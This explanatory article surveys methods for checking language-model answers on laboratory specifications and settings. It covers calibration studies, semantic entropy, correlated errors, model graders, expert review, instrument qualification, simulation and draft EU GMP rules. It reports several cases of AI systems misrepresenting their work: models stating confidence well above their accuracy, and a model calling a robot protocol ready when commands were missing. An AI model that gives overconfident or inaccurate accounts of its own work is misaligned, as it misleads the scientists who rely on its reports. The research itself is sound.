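A calculation can show that a figure is impossible, but not that a possible figure is correct. Pressure limits of 400 and 600 bar are both reasonable for a chromatography column, and so is a pH range of 1 to 12. This is a serious limitation because a specification that belongs to a different product is still physically possible.

The radar protocol itself contains such errors. As first published, it describes two Texas Instruments radar modules, the IWR1443BOOST and the IWR6843ISK, as 24 GHz and 77 GHz devices respectively. In its product list, Texas Instruments gives 77 GHz for the first and 60 GHz for the second. The company's page for the IWR1443BOOST gives a range of 76 to 81 GHz, which the protocol assigns to the IWR6843ISK. The published explanation of why the protocol fails mentions only the plate, not these frequency errors.

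A textbook formula does reveal one inconsistency. The smallest separation at which a radar can distinguish two objects is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency band. The protocol gives the supposed 24 GHz module a bandwidth of 250 MHz and a resolution of 15 cm, but the formula gives

3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 250 × 10⁶) = 0.6 m

At least one of the two figures must therefore be wrong, though the formula doesn't show which. The figures for the IWR6843ISK pass the same test, since a bandwidth of 5 GHz does give the stated resolution of 3 cm. But Texas Instruments lists that module at 60 GHz, so a specialist could remove the plate, confirm the calculation and still order the wrong radar.

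## What a model's confidence, repeated answers and other models can show

A textbook formula can't show whether a column's pressure limit is 400 or 600 bar, and finding the right data sheet can take several minutes. Asking the model whether it is sure, repeating the question or pasting the answer into another model takes only seconds. These checks catch some errors. But unless the software also searches for documents, they rely on what models learned in training, so they often miss errors that were common in the training text.

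### Asking the model how sure it is

A model asked how confident it is in a pH limit might reply "95%", but it generates that number the same way it generated the limit, one token at a time. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training text teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often such people are right. Manuals and catalogues rarely express doubt about the specifications they state.

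A model's stated confidence still carries some information, and the model may contain more than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal calculations. The model's stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern (the cosine between the two directions was below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle). Training can bring the two closer together. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence accurately still made errors but gave most of them low confidence.

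Mirza and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on ChemBench and concluded that the models made overconfident predictions about chemistry. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues measured the same tendency on general questions. Across eleven models and six question sets, stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right.

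The gap depended on how hard the questions were, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting nine points. Most models were underconfident on fairly easy science questions and overconfident on logic problems, where they got 58.6% right. People show the same pattern, probably because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

To vary the difficulty precisely, the team asked models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current minimum age. The models also stated the chance that their prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real chance. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. The table shows averages over all the ranges for six of the models.

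| Model | Stated confidence (%) | Real chance of being right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 54.0 |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and their confidence was much closer to their accuracy. But Michael and colleagues found the most overconfidence on hard questions, and a question about a specification printed in only one manual is hard for a model.

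### Has calibration improved?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some asked for one exact detail from a known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, which is a little like asking for a figure from a manual. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one):

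B = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total before averaging, while one given with 30% confidence adds 0.09. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest models.

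The Brier score depends on accuracy and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as on calibration, so a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove poor calibration. A model that always stated 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model can't score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite, which scored higher, was clearly miscalibrated.

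The best models seem much worse calibrated on harder questions. Phan and colleagues also asked models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured how far each group's confidence was from its accuracy. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and got half of them right would have a calibration error of 40 points. When the exam came out, errors were above 80 points. In November 2026, the model in first place had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 51 points on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard in May.

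Calibration error has fallen since the exam came out partly because accuracy has risen. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of about 86 points if it got 8% of the questions right, but 39 points if it got 55% right, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. The second-place model is better evidence of progress, because its error was only 20 points with an accuracy of 46.5%. Faulty official answers also make models look more overconfident than they are, though probably not by 39 points.

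*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

Asking a model for its confidence level takes one extra sentence. A low number is a good reason to open the manual, but a high number is much weaker evidence that the manual is unnecessary. A single number is also of little use for an answer that makes several claims. If each of five independent claims has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

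### Asking the same question again

A model that has not learned a figure may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their software asks a question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. Answers are grouped by meaning because "up to pH 9" and "the maximum is pH 9" are the same answer in different words.

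Suppose a chemist asks for the highest pH that Agilent recommends for the ZORBAX SB-C18. The correct answer is 8. The table shows three invented sets of ten answers.

| Answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| pH 9 five times, pH 8 three times, pH 11.5 twice | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| pH 8 ten times | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |
| pH 9 ten times | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

The varied answers in the first row are a warning sign, although the most common one is still wrong. The other two rows have the same entropy, but one set of answers is right and the other is wrong. A model could give pH 9 every time if its training had firmly linked the SB-C18 to the pH limit of the more common Eclipse Plus. Errors learned from the training text tend to repeat in this way, whereas invented figures tend to vary. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and designed the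 method only for arbitrary errors.

The grouping can also go wrong, because the software puts two answers together only if each implies the other. "pH 1 to 8" implies "no higher than pH 8", but not the reverse, so the software might count two correct answers as a disagreement. In a published example, it separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year.

In tests on trivia, life sciences and mathematics, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the other methods tested reached at most 70%. The models in those tests are now very old. For longer texts, the researchers used software to split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask GPT-4 those questions. Checking a reply about a failing pump this way would take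 many more requests than generating it.

Asking "are you sure?" in the same chat is a weaker test than generating each answer separately, as the researchers did. In the same chat, the first answer is part of the text the model continues from, which makes a repeat more likely.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this method misses. They counted an error as consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further answers all had the same wrong meaning. They compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more.

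Repeating a question can reveal a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 specifications wrong, and 22 of those wrong answers change when the questions are repeated. Repetition then reveals almost three quarters of its errors. If a larger model gets only 12 wrong, but 8 of those answers stay the same, repetition reveals just a third. The larger model is still the better choice because it makes fewer errors overall.

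When one Llama model answered science questions, semantic entropy was higher for an error than for a right answer 88% of the time if the model's wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time if it consistently repeated the same error. This drop is largely a result of how the researchers selected the consistent errors, which had to show no variation. Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. A detector trained on the model's internal calculations fell from 92% to 79%, so consistent errors look more like right answers even in those calculations.

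The largest model in the size comparison had 72 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in today's best models. But newer models have shown the same basic problem. In PhysDox, Liu and colleagues found that about one in five unanimous labels was wrong.

### Asking a different model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

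Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement doesn't require a common source. Test writers include tempting wrong options, which attract people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Chance is therefore a low standard of comparison, but the agreement still matters to anyone who treats a second model's answer as an independent opinion.

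The table compares independent errors with shared ones for two hypothetical models that each get 80% of pressure limits right when choosing among four plausible values. The 60% rate of matching errors comes from Kim and colleagues, but the 14% of questions that both models miss is an assumption.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 74 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 8.4 |
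| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 2% | 10% |

If the models share errors, agreement between them lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 10%. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would estimate 2%.

Models share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text. If a dealer's page listed the wrong pH range for a column and other sites copied it, models from several companies may have learned the mistake, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. The erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" persisted in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from competing companies. Similar product names can also lead different models to give the same wrong figure, the one for the more common product.

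*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average, as a share of the variance of one forecast, is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three independent forecasts would leave 33% of the variance of a single forecast. At a correlation of 0.77 between forecasts, averaging leaves 85%, so asking three models is only slightly better than asking one. The problem is probably smaller for questions about laboratory equipment, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, while a specification such as a column's pressure limit is already fixed and published.

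Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. A larger Llama model consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that a Qwen model made consistently. This is compatible with the 60% figure, because that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the Llama model got right. The Qwen model also wrote free-form answers, which can be wrong in more ways than answers chosen from three options.

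A second model can therefore catch many errors that repeating the question would miss, with one more request. In the shared-error example, the second model gives a different answer in 11.6 of the 20 cases where the first is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so the chemist still has to find the data sheet.

### Having a model grade the answer

Some people also ask a model to judge whether an answer is correct. If the grader has no reference answer, errors it shares with the model being graded affect the grade. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key for others, less accurate models were overrated because their wrong answers were marked correct wherever the grader had made the same mistakes. This overrating was strongest for models from the grader's own company. More accurate models were underrated because their right answers were marked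 wrong on questions the grader had got wrong.

Seeing the answer can also influence a grader. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this. One copy of a model answers from retrieved documents, a second turns that answer into separate questions, and a third answers those questions from the same documents without seeing the first copy's answer. Any mismatch between the first and third copies' answers counts as an error. Training a small model this way greatly reduced its hallucinations. But all the copies rely on the same documents, so if the search returns the manual for the wrong instrument, they may agree on the wrong figure.

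Benchmarks usually give the grader a reference answer, which makes grading much easier. In the Lab Engineers benchmark, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 Max score answers from 1 to 5 against a reference. GPT-4o-mini mostly gave 4 or 5 to answers written with retrieval and 3 or 4 to those without. Qwen3 Max scored the two groups further apart, mostly giving 2 or 3 to the answers without retrieval. The chemists had also preferred the answers with retrieval about two thirds of the time, and the researchers concluded that model graders can stand in for expert preference.

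This shows that the graders and the chemists favoured the same kind of answer, but they may have disagreed about individual answers. If an expert and a model each prefer the retrieval answer in 66 of 100 pairs, they could make the same choice in anywhere from 32 to all 100 pairs. They would match in about 55 if their choices were unrelated. GPT-4o-mini had also written the reference answers from the same manuals that the retrieval software searched. This may have favoured answers with similar content, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation because Qwen3 Max gave a similar result.

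GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked every answer in LabOPBench. To check their scores, two experts independently marked about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. Li and colleagues compared the average scores in each of five categories. The marking models' averages differed from the experts' by between −0.59 and +1.39 percentage points.

Averages can match even when every individual mark is wrong, as in this invented example.

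| Answer | Expert's mark (0–3) | Model's mark (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both averages are 50% of the available marks, but the model gave its highest mark to a poor answer and took two points off the best one. These errors wouldn't matter much to someone comparing models across hundreds of questions, because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low, but they would matter to a chemist who acted on answer D.

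The model and expert marks were probably much closer than that. One LabOPBench category has only 30 questions, so the experts marked about six answers in it. A difference of 1.39 percentage points across six answers is a quarter of a mark in total. Large errors could still have cancelled out, but probably not in all five categories. Publishing how often the model and expert marks matched on individual answers would settle the question. The check also covered answers from just one model.

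The LabOPBench graders had a reference answer and scoring criteria that experts had prepared for each question. Someone who asks a model to grade advice about a failing pump has neither. If they had a reliable reference answer, they would have little need for the grade.

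## Expert review and trials on the instrument

A specialist can often judge advice about a failing pump without a reference answer, by inspecting the pump and drawing on experience with past faults. But specialists miss errors when they read an answer only once, and a structured review catches more. Laboratories can then test a proposed setting on the instrument, using the checks they already apply to any new setting.

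### What a careful review involves

It helps to score each claim separately. The constructed answer about the missing peak made five claims, and most of its advice was sound, so a reviewer giving it a single mark might reasonably choose 4 out of 5. But the wrong pH range could ruin a column, and a separate mark for that claim would make the error obvious.

A second reviewer also helps. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors, independently of each other, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% will get past both. Colleagues with similar training will miss more of the same errors. Reviewers also need to finish marking before they compare marks, because people tend to adjust their marks towards one they have already seen.

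A written rubric lists what both reviewers should look for. For a specification, it might require the exact product, the unit and the conditions. "A resolving power of 120,000" would lose marks for leaving out the m/z value, even if the rest of the answer is well written. Some criteria are harder to define, and the chemists in the Lab Engineers benchmark agreed least about whether a reply admitted uncertainty.

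If the reviewers still disagree, a third person can decide, preferably by checking the evidence. For example, if one reviewer remembers a pressure limit of 400 bar and the other remembers 600, a third person's memory adds little, but the data sheet will give the correct limit. A third opinion is more useful for a diagnosis, which no document can confirm.

Expert review and trials on the instrument take time. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were experts, but they had only a few minutes per question and let many wrong answers through.

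### Ten scientists and a list of errors

Martin-Boyle and colleagues examined which errors experts notice unaided and which they find only when told what to look for. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on a model's answers. They then worked with a third scientist, a model developer and a researcher in human-computer interaction to sort the problems into a list of 20 types of error.

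Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then each chose three papers they had written and wrote twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they read the model's answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought was wrong. They then reviewed the answers again using 34 questions based on the error list.

The table shows how many of the ten reported some of the errors in each part of the session.

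| Type of error | Noticed unaided | Found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented technical properties | 3 | Not on the list |

Six scientists noticed some invented content unaided, but no more than three noticed any particular type. Only one deliberately checked the citations. Another found a mistake by chance, because the model had got that scientist's name wrong. The list made the biggest difference for citations, although the paper's text names only five of the eight scientists counted in its table. The list made little difference for misunderstandings of the science, which the scientists were already looking for.

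The team added invented technical properties, which include made-up limits and capabilities, to the list of errors only after the ten scientists had finished, so the list couldn't help them with errors of this type. This type is the closest to a false specification. In one example, a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the model listed processes that included reflection, refraction and absorption. The scientist objected that such an optic works by diffraction, as its name suggests, not by those other processes. A reader who knew less about optics would probably have accepted the model's answer.

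Omissions can mislead as well. When asked how a team had tested its microphones before use, the model correctly named four measurements but left out the frequency and sound level of the sensitivity test. The experts considered the answer misleading because it lacked those conditions.

The study included only ten scientists, all recruited through internal networks at one NASA research centre. The list always came second, so part of its benefit may have come from reading the answers twice. The table counts people rather than errors, so it doesn't show what share of the false statements the scientists caught. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is small and old, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a reviewer who doesn't think to check a citation would miss a false one from a newer model too. The scientists found the 34 questions tiring, so a laboratory would need a much shorter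 list for everyday use.

### How laboratories qualify an instrument

Even a perfect review can show only that an answer agrees with experts and documents, not that the laboratory's own instrument is working properly. Laboratories use instrument qualification, a set of documented tests, to show that an instrument is suitable, correctly installed and performing as required.

The best-known guidance is general chapter 1058 of the US Pharmacopeia (USP), a collection of quality standards for medicines. The trade magazine Spectroscopy calls the chapter's process the 4Qs model, after its four stages. The table shows how these stages apply to an HPLC pump, using invented requirements.

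| Stage | What the laboratory does | Example for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Design qualification | Defines what the instrument must do, before buying it | Deliver 0.2 to 2 mL per minute at up to 600 bar |
| Installation qualification | Checks that the right instrument has arrived and that staff have installed it correctly | Record the model, serial number and software version |
| Operational qualification | Tests whether it meets its specifications in this laboratory | Collect and weigh the liquid pumped in ten minutes |
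| Performance qualification | Tests whether it keeps doing the work the laboratory needs | Inject a standard regularly and compare the results with set limits |

The operational test needs only a balance and a clock. At 1.00 mL per minute, the pump should deliver 10.0 mL of water in ten minutes, which weighs about 9.98 g at 20 °C. If the collected water weighs 9.78 g, the true flow rate is 0.98 mL per minute, or 2% too low. No language model could supply that figure, because it has to be measured on the particular pump and may differ on another day.

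A laboratory can check a model's advice against its qualification records, which show the range over which it has tested the instrument. If the laboratory tested the pump only up to 2 mL per minute, a recommended flow rate of 3 mL per minute is outside that range, even if the data sheet allows it. According to a diagram in an Agilent white paper, using an instrument outside its existing qualification limits requires new tests, as a major upgrade does.

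According to Spectroscopy (2025), chapter 1058 describes best practice, while mandatory chapters numbered below 1000 set the parameters and acceptance criteria for many techniques. Chromatography is an exception because its chapter, 621, contains no qualification parameters. Chapter 1058 itself specifies no limits, so if a model's answer cites it for a limit on a pump's flow accuracy, the citation is wrong even if the figure is sensible.

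A model may also describe an outdated or unofficial version of the chapter. A revision proposed in 2025 would organize qualification into three phases covering the instrument's whole life. ECA Academy's *Proposed Update to USP &lt;1058&gt; on Analytical Instrument and System Qualification* quotes the proposal as calling qualification "not a single event but an assurance journey". In June 2026, USP held a workshop on implementing the new version, according to ECA Academy's *USP AISQ Virtual Workshop*.

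### Daily checks and method validation

An instrument can pass its yearly tests and still fail between them, so chromatographers run a system suitability test before their samples. They inject a known mixture several times and check, for example, that neighbouring peaks separate, that the peaks have the right shape and that repeat injections agree. If a model has suggested a new gradient, this test quickly shows whether the known compounds still separate. It doesn't replace performance qualification, for which chapter 1058 requires the user to define the tests, the acceptance criteria and how often to run them.

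A blank is a sample that contains everything except the substance of interest, so any signal it gives must come from something else, such as the solvent, the glassware or the previous sample. A model can suggest a dozen sources of contamination for the unexplained signal at a mass-to-charge ratio of 441 in the Lab Engineers benchmark. But if the signal also appears when the chemist injects pure solvent, the sample isn't the source.

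A certified reference material has a documented value for a property, such as concentration or pH, and a stated uncertainty for that value. Measuring the material shows whether the instrument's results are correct, which repeat injections can't show because they only test whether the results are consistent.

Method validation covers the whole procedure, from preparing the sample to calculating the result. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to validate methods that they have developed themselves and standard methods that they have modified. A laboratory that changes a standard method on a model's advice therefore has to show that the changed method still works. One common test is recovery, in which a chemist adds a known amount of the substance to a real sample and measures how much of it the method finds:

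recovery = (result after adding − result before adding) / amount added

A chemist measures 20 mg of a substance in a sample, then adds 10 mg more. If the new result is 26 mg, the recovery is 6 of the 10 mg added, or 60%. The method is losing or failing to detect the other 4 mg, perhaps because something in the sample interferes. Testing the method on a clean standard might not reveal this problem.

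### A buffer that reads 2.93

Measuring a reference standard can reveal a wrong setting that the instrument accepts. A pH meter calculates pH from a voltage, which changes by about 59 mV per pH unit at 25 °C. To calibrate it, a chemist puts the electrode into two buffers, solutions of known pH, and the meter fits a straight line through the two voltages.

Suppose the chemist's buffers are pH 7.00 and 9.21, but a model recommends a menu setting meant for a set whose alkaline buffer is pH 10.01. The meter will then treat a voltage change caused by 2.21 pH units as if it came from 3.01. With an otherwise perfect electrode, it will display

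displayed pH = 7.00 + (true pH − 7.00) × 3.01/2.21

Returning the electrode to the alkaline buffer gives a reading of 10.01, exactly what the meter expects, so a chemist who trusts the display may conclude that the calibration worked. A third buffer, which played no part in the calibration, reveals the error. If its certified value is pH 4.01, the meter will display

7.00 + (4.01 − 7.00) × 3.01/2.21 ≈ 2.93

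Without this check, a chemist who adjusted a mobile phase until the meter showed 2.50 would have a pH of about 3.70, an error of more than one pH unit. That error could change when acidic compounds leave the column, and the chemist might then spend days looking for a fault in the column. Many meters also display the slope of the line as a percentage of its theoretical value, which is usually above 90% for a healthy electrode. Here it is 2.21/3.01, or 73%.

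Smaller differences are harder to judge, because both the reading and the certified value are uncertain. A common rule treats a difference as real if it is larger than

2 × √(u₁² + u₂²)

where u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the reading and the certified value. If these are 0.02 and 0.01 pH units, the limit is about 0.045. A reading of 4.06 for the 4.01 buffer would just exceed it and deserve investigation, while a reading of 4.04 would not.

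### When a trial is the wrong first check

The buffer test is safe because a wrong reading does no harm. Some settings can damage the instrument or injure someone on the first try, so they have to be checked against the manufacturer's document before anyone uses them.

Nobody should check a language model's answer about a centrifuge's maximum speed by running the centrifuge at that speed. A centrifuge spins samples in a rotor, and the force on the rotor rises with the square of the speed. If the limit is 12,000 revolutions per minute and the language model gives 15,000, the force will be (15/12)² ≈ 1.56 times what the manufacturer allows, and the rotor could break apart.

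The same applies to the pressure limit of a column, the alignment of a powerful laser and the question of which chemicals may share a waste bottle. Safety features don't remove the need for the right figure. Most HPLC pumps let users set a pressure at which the pump stops, but this doesn't protect the column if the user takes the limit from a model's answer and it is too high.

A successful trial can also be misleading, because one good run doesn't show that the equipment will survive the setting. For example, the silica particles in many columns dissolve slowly at high pH. A chemist who follows a model's advice to run such a column at pH 10 may get excellent peaks on the first day, conclude that the advice was sound, and find the column ruined weeks later.

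### Testing a protocol in simulation

Simulation can test a model's commands without risking the equipment. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had six models turn a routine procedure for copying DNA into robot commands, then ran the commands in a virtual copy of a laboratory where robots move plates of samples between instruments. The simulation stopped if two objects collided, if a plate was missing or if a robot couldn't reach a position.

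Five of the six models produced a first protocol that couldn't work because it left out the commands to open two instruments before the robot arm put a plate in. GPT-5 made no errors. The others needed two or three runs to correct the physical errors that the simulation reported.

The models' accuracy scores hid how serious the mistake was. Claude Opus 4.1 included 16 of the 18 required steps and added no harmful ones, so its F1 score was

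2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 0 + 2) ≈ 0.94

That looks excellent, but on the real equipment the arm would have pushed a plate against a closed lid.

Asking a model to check its own work was less effective. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan that would have left two plates in one instrument. When asked to look for mistakes, the model found and fixed this conflict, then fixed a new one caused by its first correction. Its final response described the protocol as ready, although the commands to open the instruments were still missing and some plates faced the wrong way. This test covered one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often such self-checks fail.

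The simulation could also miss errors, because it modelled the robots but not the chemistry or biology. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's protocol passed every check after three runs, but it didn't include removing the plate's seal before an instrument measured the light from the samples. The omission would not have caused a collision, but it would have made the results wrong. A researcher found it by reading the protocol.

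The team then ran one of the system's protocols on real equipment. The test samples gave strong signals, the controls stayed at background level, and the values were consistent with those a scientist obtained by hand. This result supports the whole process of simulation, human review and a real run with controls, but only for one procedure.

### Protocols with the right format and the wrong assumption

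*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories. Other software then checks, among other things, that the devices in each protocol exist, that the steps can run in order and that every setting is within its allowed range. The agent corrects any errors the software finds.

The agent produced a correct protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials, or 97%. All the trials involved mixing colours in a virtual laboratory, so the result may not extend to more varied work. One of the two failures was a programming mistake. In the other, the agent mixed the colours without fetching a beaker first.

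On other tasks, the agent made assumptions that the checking software could not check. Given a short request to optimize a crystallization process, it aimed only for a high yield, although the original process also optimized purity and impurity removal. In a weighing protocol, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such protocols "structurally valid but semantically imprecise" and say that most errors came from assumptions the agent made without asking.

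How much the balance assumption matters depends on the experiment. If the empty balance reads 0.012 g, a 0.500 g sample will read 0.512 g (2.4% too high), and a 0.050 g sample will read 0.062 g (24% too high). But the error cancels if the protocol subtracts the reading for an empty vial from the reading for the same vial when filled. The checking software can confirm that the balance exists and that the command is valid, but it can't distinguish these cases without information about the purpose of the weighing.

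The team counted all ten of the agent's weighing protocols as correct, even though it also reported the assumption about zeroing. The success rates therefore probably measure whether the agent chose the right steps, not whether every detail would suit the scientist. The agent did better when it could ask questions. For the crystallization request, it asked for the goals, which the scientist hadn't given. Someone using an ordinary chat model can get part of this benefit by asking it to list its assumptions and then checking whether they hold in the laboratory.

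### What the rules require for medicines

Laboratories that test medicines can't choose freely among these checks. USP states that all instruments used to test medicines against its standards need to be qualified as "fit for intended use". This requirement applies whether a setting came from a manual, a colleague or a language model.

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspection authorities, have drafted rules for AI that would become Annex 22 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the draft, published as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, companies should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One reason is that the draft allows only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, which language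 models often don't.

Companies could still use language models for less critical work, but qualified and trained staff would always be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable. A technician could probably ask a model to explain how a detector works. Letting a model decide whether a batch of medicine passes a purity test would be a critical use.

These rules are not yet in force. The consultation ended in October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected a final document by the end of 2026. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

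The final version may be less strict. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop held in June and July 2026, the consultation suggested support for allowing language models. The agency asked experts how reliably safeguards can prevent invented data and incorrect recommendations, and whether some decisions are too critical to involve language models, whatever the safeguards and human oversight.

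The draft also says that if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the company should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review or test every output.

But checking each output separately can miss a pattern. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months of results then showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, though some should have been. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile" that rarely appeared in reports from this site, which did packaging. The company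 now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.
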